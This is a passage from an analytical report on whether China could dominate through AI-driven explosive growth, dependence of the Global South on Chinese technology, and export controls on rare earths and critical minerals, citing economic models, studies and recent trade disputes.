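| 0 | 20 | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| 40 | 100 | 16.7 | 6 | 2 |
| 49 | 1,000 | 19.6 | 51 | 2 |

The larger economy's output would become infinite in year 50, which is impossible, so something has to slow its growth before then. The argument requires only that growth become very fast before it slows.

Davidson also explains the effect as a time lag. If one country's economy is 50 per cent larger than another's and both grow at 3 per cent a year, the smaller one is about 14 years behind. Suppose both then follow the same accelerating path, still 14 years apart. Once output doubles every two years, the 14-year lag equals seven doublings, and the leader's economy is $2^7 = 128$ times as large.

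AI leads have been much shorter than 14 years. If two countries were otherwise equal, a seven-month lead would make the leader's output 128 times the other's only if output doubled every month. Davidson thinks doubling times of weeks may eventually be possible. He originally guessed that machines and factories would double about once a year just after AI can do all human work, but he later came to think faster growth was more plausible. With one doubling a year, the same lead would make the leader's economy only 1.5 times as large as the other country's.

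### Trade and missing suppliers

In the equation, each country grows only from its own output. Real countries trade, so a group of trading partners grows more like a single economy. If a country with a quarter of world output stopped trading with the others, they could trade among themselves and outgrow it. Davidson concludes that a country or trading bloc would need more than half of world output to outgrow the rest. It might still trade with them, but because it could outgrow them without trade, it could insist on terms that preserved its lead.

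But no country makes everything it needs. Without ASML, for example, a country would have to rediscover how to build the most advanced lithography machines. Davidson imagines that a sudden end to trade cuts every country's output to a third of its previous level. A leader that had more than half of world output would still have more than half, and it might recover quickly if its economy was doubling every year. It would lose less output if it separated gradually.

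This answer depends on both sides losing about equally. China would lose lithography machines and advanced memory, which are among the things an AI economy would most need to grow. Their makers would also have strong bargaining power. If China offered ASML poor terms, ASML could wait some months for another country's AI to catch up and work with that country instead.

### Copying the leader's technology

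Davidson finds the spread of technology the most convincing objection to his argument. Copying an invention is usually easier than making it, and Japan and later China grew faster than the United States partly by adopting technology that others had developed. Foreign companies could take apart the leader's robots and learn from its AI models.

Companies in the leading country could also profit from helping foreigners. AI labour is worth most when combined with workers, machines and raw materials, and most of these are abroad. An AI company could make a lot of money by showing workers in a German factory how to build better robots. The robots would then be in Germany, where the government could tax them and factories could use them to build the next generation. To outgrow the rest of the world, the leading country's government would have to ban many such sales, even though each ban would make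 its own country poorer in the short run.

Davidson therefore thinks the plan would take an unusually large and well-coordinated effort. He suggests that a small group might make this effort after using obedient AI to seize power, or that a bloc of allies might make it to outgrow countries whose political systems they feared.

Britain tried something similar during the Industrial Revolution. It banned skilled workers from emigrating and companies from exporting machinery, as *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) recounts. People regularly smuggled out machines and blueprints between the 1780s and the 1840s, and Britain eventually gave up. Samuel Slater, who had trained in an English cotton mill, memorized the designs and sailed to the United States in 1789. He soon had a water-powered mill running in Rhode Island.

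If AI made the leader's technology improve 100 times faster, a rival that took a year to copy a robot would end up with an obsolete one. But the rival could use its own AI to copy faster, and designing a robot is easier with a working example to study. Copying would probably fail only if the rival's AI was much worse, so this route to dominance also depends on a large lead in AI.

Davidson's last objection is that the leaders would set a precedent. If 51 of 100 people with equal shares of the economy traded only with each other and outgrew the other 49, then 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the remaining 25. People who foresaw this might refuse to start. Davidson is less worried about this, because a shared ideology could hold a bloc together and a government could stop part of its own country from breaking away. China would not have this problem if it acted alone, but Russia or Pakistan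 might hesitate to join a Chinese bloc that could later abandon them.

### Claiming resources in space

Davidson also argues that a country that controlled most of the solar system would have vastly more energy than all the others combined, because less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches Earth. It is unclear whether a country with, say, 60 per cent of world output could take over 90 per cent of the solar system's resources, since other countries would have a strong reason to claim their own share first.

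Even if countries claimed space in proportion to their share of the world economy, expansion into space could make a temporary lead permanent. Suppose better technology gives one country 90 per cent of world output. As its technology approaches physical limits, the others catch up and its share falls. But if it has already claimed 90 per cent of the solar system, the others can't gain a larger share of that territory just by matching its technology.

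Space would therefore be more useful for keeping dominance than for gaining it, unless the first country to arrive could take nearly everything. It would also matter fairly late, because economies could grow a lot before they had to collect energy off the planet. Erdil and Besiroglu's figures imply that the sunlight reaching Earth carries about 1,000 times as much energy as people use. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries from claiming territory in space, but it has no way to force a dominant state to comply.

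### What China would need

China produces about 17 per cent of world output at market prices. To reach half, its share would have to roughly triple, and its output relative to everyone else's would have to rise almost fivefold. China has achieved a comparable rise before, from less than 4 per cent of world output in 2000 to about 18 per cent in 2021. But it started from a low level and could adopt a great deal of foreign technology, and a country at the technological frontier has less to copy.

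Davidson cites the precedent of Britain, whose share of world output rose from 1 per cent to 8 per cent between 1500 and 1900. If China's output relative to the rest of the world also rose eightfold, its share would reach about 62 per cent. The precedent is weak, though, because Britain's rise took 400 years and it never came close to producing half of the world's output.

The table below shows how long China would take to go from 17 per cent of world output to half. In the last column, the rest of the world shares in the boom and grows half as fast as China.

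| China's yearly growth | Rest of the world grows 3% a year | Rest of the world grows half as fast as China |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 82 years | 66 years |
| 10% | 24 years | 34 years |
| 18% | 12 years | 20 years |
| 30% | 7 years | 13 years |
| 100% | 2.4 years | 5.5 years |

China's economy has recently grown by about 5 per cent a year, according to official figures, and it grew by around 10 per cent a year for long periods while catching up. The 18 per cent rate comes from a scenario in which AI takes 20 years to automate all work. The economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh developed the scenario, and *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) describes it. Even if its economy doubled every year, China would need more than 14 months to reach half of world output, and 14 months is the largest AI gap that Epoch AI has measured since 2023. To reach half within a seven-month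 lead, its economy would have to double about every three months.

China would do better if growth depended mainly on building things. Trammell and Korinek review economic models and find that growth would rise dramatically if machines could make more machines without human labour. Automating research would speed up this growth but might not be enough by itself. China already leads the world in manufacturing, and in 2024 it installed more than half of the world's new industrial robots. It would have less need than the United States to use its AI in foreign factories, so more of the new robots would be on its own territory.

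China's high saving rate would help too. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate how cheap AI workers would have to be for the economy to grow by more than 30 per cent a year without any further technological progress. If $c$ is the cost in dollars of building an AI system that can do one person's work and $s$ is the share of output that a country saves and invests, the condition is

$$c \le 150{,}000 \times s^{10/7}.$$

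A country that saves 20 per cent of its output needs AI workers that cost less than about $15,000 each. At 40 per cent, slightly below China's actual rate, they can cost up to about $40,000. The formula uses American data and leaves out the cost of robot bodies, so the numbers are only a rough guide to China. China's savings would also be of limited use if it couldn't make or buy enough chips.

Beijing could probably stop technology from leaving the country more easily than Washington could. In July 2025, China began requiring licences to transfer some battery-making technology abroad. But Chinese companies let anyone download many of their strongest AI models, and BYD and the battery maker CATL are building factories in Hungary. Beijing could order companies to stop both, but the companies would lose foreign customers and local governments would lose tax revenue.

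China's reliance on exports makes this harder. It exported about $1.2 trillion more in goods than it imported in 2025, and household spending is only about 40 per cent of its GDP. If China kept its best products at home, many factories would have too few customers. The state could buy the surplus and use it to build more factories. This might work for a long time in a fully automated economy, but in today's economy it would probably leave many factories unused.

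China might avoid some of this conflict by exporting finished goods but not the machines that make them. Foreign firms would learn less about how to build cars from a car than from a robotic production line. Cheap exports could also drive foreign factories out of business, which would leave other countries with less industry to grow from. Their governments would probably not allow this indefinitely. In October 2024, for example, the European Union imposed extra tariffs of up to 35 per cent on Chinese electric cars.

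### Whether AI would make growth explode

Erdil and Besiroglu define explosive growth as world output rising by more than 30 per cent in a year, roughly ten times the usual rate. They review three arguments for expecting this from AI and nine against. The main argument in favour is that doubling all workers and machines should roughly double output, and a larger economy would also produce more new ideas. If output could buy workers, growth would keep speeding up. The counterarguments include regulation, shortages of land and energy, and the difficulty of automating physical work. They consider each unlikely to prevent explosive growth, and conclude that such growth is about as likely as not this century if AI can do nearly all human work.

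Explosive growth might still widen a lead much less than Davidson's equation suggests. Erdil and Besiroglu describe growth as

$$\frac{dY}{dt} \propto Y^c,$$

which speeds up whenever $c$ is greater than 1. Davidson's equation has $c = 2$, while their estimates point to something closer to 1.3. Take the two economies with outputs of 20 and 10 again. By the time the larger one has grown fiftyfold, it is 51 times as large as the other if $c = 2$, but only about six times as large if $c = 1.3$. The gap would keep widening, but the follower would have much more opportunity to copy the leader.

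The main dispute is over how much bottlenecks would limit growth. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) treats an economy as a chain of tasks that must all be done, so the slowest tasks limit total output. A hospital with unlimited AI diagnosis, for example, would still need someone to operate on patients. Jones and Tonetti fit their model to American history since 1950 and simulate the future. If AI continues past patterns of automation, growth reaches only 2.5 per cent a year by 2075. If the whole economy instead automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth explodes, but not until about 2060.

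The historical data behind these projections are uncertain. Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT to estimate which tasks machines had taken over in each year, a measurement they call "heroic". The model may also be a poor guide to robots that can do almost any physical task, since no earlier machine could. But *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) shows in a formal model that if even one essential physical task could not be automated, human labour would remain necessary however much compute there was.

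Growth can be very fast for a while despite bottlenecks. In an example by Erdil and Besiroglu, people have to do a quarter of all tasks, and the other tasks are poor substitutes for these. Making the other tasks almost free would still increase output about eightfold. Growth would average 23 per cent a year if this took ten years, but only 5 per cent if it took 40.

Davidson has since worked on the same problem with Halperin and two other economists. Their paper, *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, reports that automating 13 per cent of tasks across the economy would be enough to make growth explosive. That result leaves out bottlenecks, though they find that automation could overcome these if it spread fast enough. They also find that automating a task in hardware research does about ten times as much for explosive growth as automating one in the production of final goods. This puts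 China at a disadvantage as long as it remains behind in chips.

Most economists expect much smaller effects. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, surveyed 69 economists between October 2025 and February 2026. Their median forecast was that the American economy would grow by 2.5 per cent a year. They gave a 14 per cent chance to a scenario of very rapid AI progress by 2030, and even in that scenario they expected growth of only 3.5 per cent in 2050, with a likely range of 1 to 7 per cent. They pointed out that power plants and data centres take years to build, and that electricity took decades to raise productivity. If China grew at 7 per cent a year and the rest of the world at 3 per cent, China would need about 42 years to reach half of world output.

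Some economists are less confident that the change will be gradual. In July 2026, sixteen Nobel laureates joined a statement warning that AI could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, *We Must Act Now*, 2026). The statement is not a growth forecast.

American productivity has improved, but by far less than Davidson's argument needs. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), released on 8 December, shows that output per hour in the third quarter was 2.4 per cent higher than a year earlier. It has grown by an average of 2.3 per cent a year since late 2019, compared with 1.5 per cent in the previous business cycle and 2.2 per cent since 1947. Output per hour fell slightly over the past year in manufacturing, where robots would have to start building more robots.

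These figures are only weak evidence against a later acceleration. The White House's *The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence* notes that many of the productivity gains of the 1990s came from investments made in the 1970s and 1980s. AI has also improved so quickly this year that most companies have had little time to reorganise around the latest models. But if factories take years to adopt AI, a Chinese lead of months would bring little extra growth before rivals had equally good models.

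### Whether rivals would wait

Davidson deliberately leaves out whether other countries would use force to avoid being outgrown. China's own rise suggests they might not. The United States kept trading with China as China's share of world output more than quadrupled after 2000, and later responded with tariffs and export controls. But that growth took two decades, made many American companies richer, and never looked likely to leave the United States economically irrelevant.

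Germany reacted differently to Russia before the First World War. Russia was growing quickly and planned to finish a major expansion of its army by 1917. In the spring of 1914, Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the German general staff, urged a preventive war while Germany could still win. China could promise not to threaten other countries after outgrowing them, but nobody could make it keep that promise. The faster it grew, the more its rivals might favor attacking while they could still win.

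Other countries would probably have time to decide how to respond. Satellites can see new factories and power stations, and at most of the growth rates in the table China would take many years to reach half of world output. China imports most of its oil and iron ore, largely by sea, so other countries could impose an embargo, which would be less dangerous than attacking a nuclear-armed state. The United States and its allies already produce more than half of world output at market prices, so they could also try to outgrow China by trading mainly with each other.

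If they did wait, China would still have to overcome American nuclear deterrence by spending some of its wealth on systems to find submarines and intercept missiles. With most of the world's factories, it might eventually succeed. The United States would see some of these systems being built too, and would have to decide whether to act before it lost its ability to retaliate.

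## Digital dependence in the Global South

China could become dominant without outgrowing the rest of the world if enough countries came to depend on its technology. In the Daily Caller's *China Could Win AI Fight* (2025), two analysts at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish Washington think tank, predict that cheap Chinese AI will spread until Beijing governs "the perceptions and behaviors of people, markets, and states". They think a lead in deployment would be enough to achieve this. The prediction is most plausible in the Global South, where many countries already rely on Chinese phone networks and few governments rule out Chinese suppliers.

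### What China has built

China announced the Digital Silk Road in 2015 as part of its overseas infrastructure programme, the Belt and Road Initiative. The Digital Silk Road includes phone networks, undersea cables, satellites, data centres, cloud services, and "smart city" systems that link cameras and sensors to a control room. *Countering the Digital Silk Road* (Chilukuri and Scanlon, 2025) describes the programme as state-enabled more than state-directed. Ministries set priorities and diplomats help arrange deals, but companies lead nearly all the projects. Chinese officials now rarely use the programme's name because it makes some foreign governments suspicious.

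Huawei is the most important company, with 31 per cent of the world market for telecom equipment, about twice the share of Nokia or Ericsson. By 2021 it had built around 70 per cent of Africa's 4G networks, according to *AI cooperation under the shadow of China's Digital Silk Road* (Thibaut, 2026). ZTE sells similar equipment, Alibaba and Tencent sell cloud services, and Hikvision sells cameras.

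Between 1997 and 2019, Chinese banks lent $14.8 billion for 99 Huawei projects around the world. Two state banks, the Export-Import Bank of China and the China Development Bank, made most of these loans. The Export-Import Bank typically requires borrowers to buy at least half of the goods from Chinese vendors.

State lending has since fallen sharply. Chilukuri and Scanlon report that the two banks cut their Belt and Road and digital lending by 86 per cent between 2016 and 2024. China committed over $14 billion a year to African infrastructure in the 2010s but less than $5 billion a year from 2020 to 2023, according to the Center for Global Development. Belt and Road deals still reached a record $213 billion in 2025, according to Reuters' *China’s resurgent Belt and Road is built to last* (2026), but companies now carry more of the risk. They are putting most of their new cloud and AI investment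 into the Middle East and Southeast Asia, where many governments can afford other suppliers and so are harder to pressure.

### What AI adds

China's main AI export so far is free models. Chan told Congress that Chinese models have overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing models, and that developers from Japan to Africa build on them. Huawei and more than a dozen Chinese start-ups also sell "AI-in-a-box", a system of chips, a model and software that customers can run on their own premises.

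Not many people in developing countries use AI yet. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report 2026 Q1* (2026) estimates that 15.4 per cent of people in the Global South used it in early 2026, compared with 27.5 per cent in the Global North. The gap had grown from 9.8 to 12.1 percentage points since the first half of 2025. iAfrica reports Microsoft's estimates for individual countries, including 14.8 per cent for Egypt, 10.1 per cent for Nigeria and 8.7 per cent for Kenya.

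Microsoft starts from anonymous data on the use of its own products, then adjusts for each country's population, internet access and mix of devices. The adjustment matters more in countries where most people go online with phones that run little Microsoft software, so the African figures are probably less reliable than the European ones.

DeepSeek's chatbot is most popular where American services face restrictions. ClickOrlando's *DeepSeek’s AI gains traction in developing nations, Microsoft report says* (2026) puts its market share at 89 per cent in China, 56 per cent in Belarus and 49 per cent in Cuba. It is also spreading quickly in Africa. Microsoft's *Global AI adoption in 2025* (2026) attributes this partly to the chatbot being free and to partnerships with companies such as Huawei. In many places it is the default chatbot on Chinese phones.

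China is much weaker in the cloud services and chips that AI runs on. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together had more than 60 per cent of the world cloud market in 2024, while Alibaba and Tencent together had 6 per cent. In 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced that the country would install 3,000 Huawei AI chips, but then retracted the statement, and the government disowned the project. Huawei has offered older chips to Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Thailand, but keeps its better ones for Chinese customers.

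### From a sale to control

For sales to give Beijing control over a government, five things have to happen:

1. The country adopts Chinese technology.
2. Replacing the technology would be slow or expensive.
3. China can withhold the technology or use it to spy.
4. The government believes that China would carry out a threat to do so.
5. The government changes an important policy to avoid the loss.

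A phone network takes years to replace, compared with minutes for a chatbot. Britain decided in July 2020 to remove Huawei from its 5G networks and gave operators until the end of 2027. Thibaut argues that the cost of switching rises as a country buys more layers of Chinese technology, because a Chinese cloud and Chinese applications fit most easily onto a Chinese network. Brazilian experts told Chilukuri and Scanlon about towns that could not afford the operating fees for their Chinese systems. The suppliers usually left the basic price unchanged but added services such as flood monitoring, which made the towns more dependent.

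China cannot switch off an open-weight model that someone has already downloaded. A ministry in Jakarta could run its copy on American chips for as long as it liked. If China stopped releasing new versions, the ministry could move to another country's model. Releasing open-weight models may be the fastest way to spread Chinese AI, but it gives Beijing the least leverage.

A company that hosts a service can cut a customer off immediately. In July 2025 Microsoft suspended services to Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner 49 per cent owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the European Union imposed sanctions on the refiner. Nayara went to court, and Microsoft restored the services within days. A Chinese cloud company could likewise cut off a foreign ministry that uses its services, and Chinese law would make it hard for the company to refuse an order from Beijing to do so.

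Phone networks fail slowly when a supplier leaves, because the equipment keeps running without new parts and updates. Russian mobile networks kept working after Ericsson and Nokia pulled out of the country in 2022. China might be able to sabotage a Huawei network remotely, but that would be an attack, which goes further than ending a contract.

For China, spying through the technology it supplies is easier than withholding it. Chilukuri and Scanlon recount that African Union staff discovered their headquarters, which Chinese companies had built and equipped, had been sending data to Shanghai every night for more than five years. China denied spying. Stolen messages could help Chinese negotiators or provide material for blackmail, but most of their value disappears once the victim finds out. Some officials in developing countries told interviewers they didn't care whether China was listening.

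China is not publicly known to have shut down another country's network to change that country's policy. The threats Chilukuri and Scanlon describe instead involved aid or loans, which China used to protect its companies' contracts. Huawei earns more than a quarter of its revenue abroad, and it would lose customers everywhere if Beijing used its equipment as a weapon. Beijing might accept that loss in a war over Taiwan, but probably not to win a vote at the United Nations.

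### Whether dependence changes foreign policy

Chinese AI has not been used abroad long enough to provide much evidence of whether it affects the foreign policy of the countries that adopt it, so the best evidence comes from Chinese loans and aid. Raess, Ren and Wagner found that democracies receiving more Chinese aid vote more like China in the UN General Assembly, but did not find this for other countries. It is hard to tell whether the aid changes votes, because China also gives more to governments that already agree with it.

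In *Shifting political influence*, Steinwand (2024) used data from 1990 to 2020 and found that countries that owed a lot to China moved away from its positions at the UN when they defaulted. Steinwand argues that this happens because China rarely writes off debt, so these governments need help from the International Monetary Fund and Western creditors. To check that default caused the shift, he also used swings in the dollar that resulted from American policy, which debtor governments can't control. The result held, with some caveats. China's influence as a lender therefore seems to shrink when its debtors default.

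In *Chinese Official Lending and Bilateral Political Alignment*, Durif, Monnier and Di Meglio compare African countries' votes with their debts to China from 2000 to 2020 and find that Chinese lending slightly reduced support for China. They try to isolate the effect of the loans by using each country's debt to China as a share of its GDP, but this is a weak test because politics can affect the debt as well as the votes.

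China uses money to seek influence. Alicia Chen's *Strategies of a Rising Power* found that Chinese government agencies committed seven times as much to a country in the years when it chaired the African Union or the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, an increase of $90 million for the average project. Chinese banks showed no such pattern. Because China doesn't control how the chairs rotate, this is good evidence of why it spends money, but it doesn't show what China gets in return.

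The clearest change in policy concerns Taiwan, which 22 governments formally recognised in early 2016 and 12 in January 2024. Steinwand cites research by Hoeffler and Sterck showing that African countries received more Chinese finance after they switched recognition to Beijing. Most of the countries that switched were small and gave up little. They were also responding to an offer of money, which is easier to accept than a threat and does not depend on AI.

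### Surveillance and repression

Chinese technology might matter more for how governments treat their own people. In *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025) collected data on 1,636 deals for surveillance AI, mainly facial recognition, between 2008 and 2021. China was the largest exporter with 250 deals, followed by the United States with 215. The average autocracy or weak democracy in their main sample made 2.2 deals with Chinese suppliers and 0.8 with American ones, while the average strong democracy made 1.6 with Chinese suppliers and 2.4 with American ones.

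Autocracies and weak democracies were especially likely to buy surveillance AI from China in years of political unrest. Their purchases of other advanced Chinese technology did not rise in those years, and neither did strong democracies' purchases of surveillance AI. This suggests that unrest leads these governments to buy surveillance. The purchases also coincided with a decline in democratic institutions, but they may not have caused it, because a government already planning a crackdown would have bought cameras as part of it.

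In *Exporting the Tools of Dictatorship*, Carter and Carter tried to separate the effect of the technology from the effect of the type of government that buys it. They studied 153 Huawei projects in 64 countries from 2000 to 2017, using data from places without such projects to estimate what would have happened in each country without them. Huawei's technology increased online surveillance, internet shutdowns, filtering and the repression of people for what they posted in autocracies, but had none of these effects in democracies.

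Their method accounts for earlier trends in each country, but it can't fully account for a ruler's secret plans. It might also understate the effect, because many contracts are confidential and some comparison countries probably had Huawei systems too. Carter and Carter did not find that autocracies were more likely than democracies to get Huawei projects once they accounted for factors such as population and income. Facial recognition sales follow a different pattern, perhaps because a phone network is useful to almost any government.

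Helping a dictator stay in power may earn China some goodwill, but it doesn't give China control over him. A ruler who is safer from protests may also find it easier to resist foreign pressure, unless he needs Chinese engineers to keep his surveillance system running. Uganda's police reportedly relied on Huawei engineers to spy on the opposition leader Bobi Wine, which Huawei denied.

### What China could threaten in Kenya

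Kenya buys technology from both China and the United States. Huawei built the government's data centre at Konza, near Nairobi, with money from the Export-Import Bank of China. It also supplies much of the network of Safaricom, Kenya's largest mobile operator, and the system behind M-Pesa, the mobile payment service that tens of millions of Kenyans use. Chilukuri and Scanlon's map of existing and planned data centres in Kenya also includes sites for Microsoft and Oracle, and an AI centre that the African company Cassava is developing with Nvidia.

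American forces use a base at Manda Bay on the Kenyan coast. Suppose China demanded that Kenya close it. The table gives rough judgements of what China could threaten.

| Threat | Harm to Kenya | Kenya's alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Block Chinese chatbots | Very small | American chatbots, or downloaded Chinese models |
| Refuse new loans | Delays to some projects | Other lenders, often with stricter conditions |
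| End support for the Konza data centre | Government services become less reliable over some months | Moving the data, which might take a year or more |
| End support for phone networks and M-Pesa | Potentially severe, but gradual | Nokia, Ericsson and other suppliers, over several years |

Refusing loans is the most credible threat because China would lose little and could do it without giving a reason. But it would do Kenya only moderate harm, particularly now that China lends less. Disrupting M-Pesa would do far more damage, but it would turn much of the country against China and encourage the United States and Europe to pay for replacements. Kenya also owes China billions of dollars, mostly for a railway, and could stop paying. China might be able to use such threats to get a contract or a friendlier statement on Taiwan, but it probably couldn't get the base closed.

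A Chinese lead in AI would make some of these threats stronger. If Kenya's hospitals and tax office relied on a hosted Chinese model that was the best available, losing access could cause serious problems within hours. But if the lead were only a few months, American companies could soon offer a model about as good. Kenya could also keep an open-weight model as a backup. The threat would be much stronger if China led by years and kept its best models closed.

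### Why governments buy, and what the United States offers

Huawei's equipment can cost 30 per cent less than its competitors', partly because of state subsidies, and Chinese companies often provide financing, construction and maintenance together. One business owner in Jakarta told Chilukuri and Scanlon that this lets local partners "press the easy button". The need for networks is large. In sub-Saharan Africa, 17 per cent of people lived out of reach of even a 3G network in 2023, according to TechCentral. El Kadi's *Unpacking China's Digital Ascent in the Global South* notes that Huawei has met little resistance from governments or citizens there.

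Costa Rica's internet use rose from 36.5 per cent in 2010 to 82.7 per cent in 2021, which Carter and Carter attribute partly to Huawei. When the president set up a unit that collected confidential personal data, prosecutors raided his offices and he closed the unit. Some projects elsewhere have gone much worse, including ineffective smart city systems in Islamabad and Lahore in Pakistan.

Beijing presents the programme as development cooperation among countries that earlier technological revolutions left behind. Thibaut finds that it emphasises training, development and national sovereignty, which many of these governments want. Huawei reportedly has more than 2,600 training academies abroad. Thibaut also thinks China wants buyers for its surplus technology and more support for government control of the internet. These motives don't make the training or networks less useful to the countries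 that receive them.

Buying American technology creates dependence too. Edward Snowden's leaks in 2013 showed how much the United States spied through its position in global networks. This year's order suspending foreigners' access to Anthropic's Mythos showed that Washington can withhold AI even from allies. Many governments therefore want both Chinese and American suppliers, so they can bargain for better prices and have an alternative if one cuts them off.

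The United States is trying to make its own offer easier to accept. In July 2025, President Trump ordered the creation of the American AI Exports Program, which supports packages that combine chips, models, cloud services and security (Steptoe, *Department of Commerce Launches American AI Exports Program*). Groups of companies had submitted 78 applications by July 2026 (Department of Commerce, *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps*, 2026). Approved groups get faster export licences and priority for federal credit (Baker Botts, *U.S. Launches Call for Proposals for American AI Exports Program*).

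American companies have better chips and models to sell than Chinese companies, but they get less help with financing. China's export credit agencies provided about 14 times as much support as their American equivalents in 2022. Washington's new chip licences could also make American supply slower and less reliable in Brazil, Indonesia and other markets the United States most wants to win.

### How much power obedience would bring

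Even if every country outside the American coalition obeyed China, they and China together would produce about 45 per cent of world output at market prices and 61 per cent at purchasing power parity. But those shares include Russia, which has nuclear weapons, and India, which keeps Huawei out of its 5G networks and has banned hundreds of Chinese apps. Without India, the share at purchasing power parity would be about 52 per cent.

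China could win almost any vote in the UN General Assembly with this support, but most Assembly resolutions are not binding. The United States, Britain and France can veto Security Council decisions. The United States can also block major decisions at the International Monetary Fund, where voting power depends largely on financial contributions.

Ports and airfields would be worth more to China than votes. If governments in Kenya, Tanzania and Gabon felt unable to refuse, China's navy could get the distant bases it lacks, though it would still lack supply ships. China could also ask obedient governments to sell their cobalt, copper or lithium only to Chinese refineries. That would threaten rich countries' industries much more directly than control of African phone networks would.

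## Export controls on rare earths and other critical minerals

China can already threaten rich countries' industries without a lead in AI or obedient governments in Africa. It refines most of the world's supply of rare earths and several other hard-to-replace materials, and it has steadily tightened export controls on them since 2023. Partly because of these controls, the United States dropped or postponed several measures against China in 2025. This is the clearest case so far of Chinese leverage over a rival great power.

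### What the minerals do

Rare earths are a group of 17 metals. The most valuable go into very strong permanent magnets made of neodymium, praseodymium, iron and boron. Manufacturers often add a little dysprosium or terbium to keep the magnets working when hot. Magnets account for about 95 per cent of rare earth consumption by value, according to the International Energy Agency's *Rare earth elements have rapidly moved to the forefront*. The magnets help to drive electric cars, move robot joints, steer missiles and position the reading arms of hard drives in data centres. Another rare earth, yttrium, goes into coatings that protect jet engine blades and the insides of chipmaking machines.

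Gallium is used in military radars, radio chips and efficient power supplies, including some for data centres. Thermal cameras and optical fibre need germanium, and almost every lithium-ion battery contains graphite. AI processors are mostly silicon, so a shortage of these materials would probably stop car factories long before it stopped data centres.

### Why refining is the chokepoint

The IEA gives these figures for the four rare earths used in magnets. The last column includes existing plants and announced projects, measured by rare earth content.

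| Stage | China's share in 2024 | Yearly capacity outside China by 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| Mining | 60% | more than 50,000 tonnes |
| Refining | 91% | less than 40,000 tonnes |
| Magnets | 94% | about 18,000 tonnes |

Rare earths are fairly common in the Earth's crust, but they occur together and are so chemically similar that separating them can take hundreds of steps. A country with a mine but no refinery therefore still depends on China. Until April 2025, for example, the American company MP Materials sent much of its ore from California to China for processing. New refineries are also hard to equip because very few companies outside China make the machinery, which can take years to arrive, according to the IEA. China has also banned the export of its separation technology since December 2023.

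Magnets could become an even tighter chokepoint, because other countries are building mines faster than magnet factories. China's share of refining has started to fall, though. The IEA's *Supply concentration, export restrictions and declining investment put critical mineral security at* (2026) estimates that share at 85 per cent in 2025 and projects a fall to 70 per cent by 2035 if planned projects open on time.

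China also makes about 99 per cent of newly produced gallium, more than 90 per cent of battery-grade graphite and around 60 per cent of refined germanium. Gallium is a by-product of refining aluminium ore. Plants in Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan made it until cheap Chinese supply drove them out of the market in the 2010s.

### The controls and their legal reach

| Announced | Materials | Restriction | Position in December 2026 |
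|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Gallium and germanium | Exporters need licences | In force |
| October 2023 | Graphite | Exporters need licences | In force |
| December 2024 | Gallium, germanium and antimony | Ban on exports to the United States | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |
| April 2025 | Seven rare earths, and magnets containing them | Exporters need licences | In force |
| October 2025 | Five more rare earths, refining technology, some battery materials and some foreign-made goods | Exporters need licences, including some outside China | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |

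The October 2025 rules went furthest because they applied to trade between other countries. A foreign company would have needed Beijing's permission to export a product if controlled Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1 per cent of the product's value, a threshold reported in Tom's Hardware's *China suspends rare-earth export control measures*. A German company selling motors to an American one, for example, could have needed a Chinese licence. Beijing would also have decided case by case whether to allow exports of materials for making advanced chips or developing AI with possible military uses. The United States has long claimed similar authority over foreign-made chips.

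Nobody knows how well China could have enforced this. It can't inspect every motor factory in Germany, but it could stop supplying companies it caught breaking the rules. On 7 November 2025, before the 0.1 per cent threshold took effect, China's commerce ministry suspended the October rules for a year (商务部, 2025).

When the one-year suspension expired, China extended it by only two months, and its statement gave no other details, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November but reached no new agreement on rare earths, according to EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026). Five days later, China also extended by two months its suspension of the ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. *China extends suspension of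 dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026), from the Chinese state outlet Global Times, adds that a separate ban on supplying the American military remains in force.

### What China obtained from Washington

The April 2025 controls worked quickly. In May, China exported 1,238 tonnes of rare earth magnets, about a quarter of what it had exported a year earlier. Ford closed a factory in Chicago for a week, and Suzuki stopped making its Swift car in Japan. The price of dysprosium in Europe roughly tripled within a month. Outside China, the price of yttrium oxide rose from around $6 a kilogram to around $270 by November, while in China it was still about $7.

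The United States retaliated by restricting sales to China of chip-design software, jet engine parts and ethane. It lifted these restrictions in the summer, after China agreed to approve rare earth exports faster. China's total magnet exports were back to normal by August.

The agreement that followed the October controls gave China more. Porylo's *China Lays Out Details Of U.S. Agreement* lists three American concessions. The United States removed a 10 per cent tariff related to fentanyl and kept a 24 per cent tariff suspended for another year. It also suspended for a year a rule that would have extended its export restrictions to companies at least half owned by firms on its blacklists.

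It is unclear how much of this China gained through rare earths, because it also made other concessions. It agreed to buy soybeans and restrict the chemicals used to make fentanyl, according to *What's at stake for Trump and Xi in Shenzhen* (Ganglani, 2026), and to end investigations into American chip companies. The suspended ownership rule is the American concession most convincingly tied to rare earths. The United States had announced the rule on 29 September, ten days before China's new controls, and FDD's *China Pauses Some Rare Earth Export Curbs While Retaining Levers of Control* (2025) links the suspension of those controls to Washington's promise to suspend the rule.

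Most of these concessions reversed or postponed measures that the United States had introduced that same year. The United States kept its main controls on AI chips and chipmaking machines. Trump approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chip a few weeks later, but no public evidence shows that minerals were the reason. China's leverage also did not stop Washington from approving about $11 billion of arms for Taiwan in December 2025. The November 2026 rule on rented chips is even stronger evidence that this leverage is limited, because the United States adopted it less than two months before the rare earth truce was due to expire.

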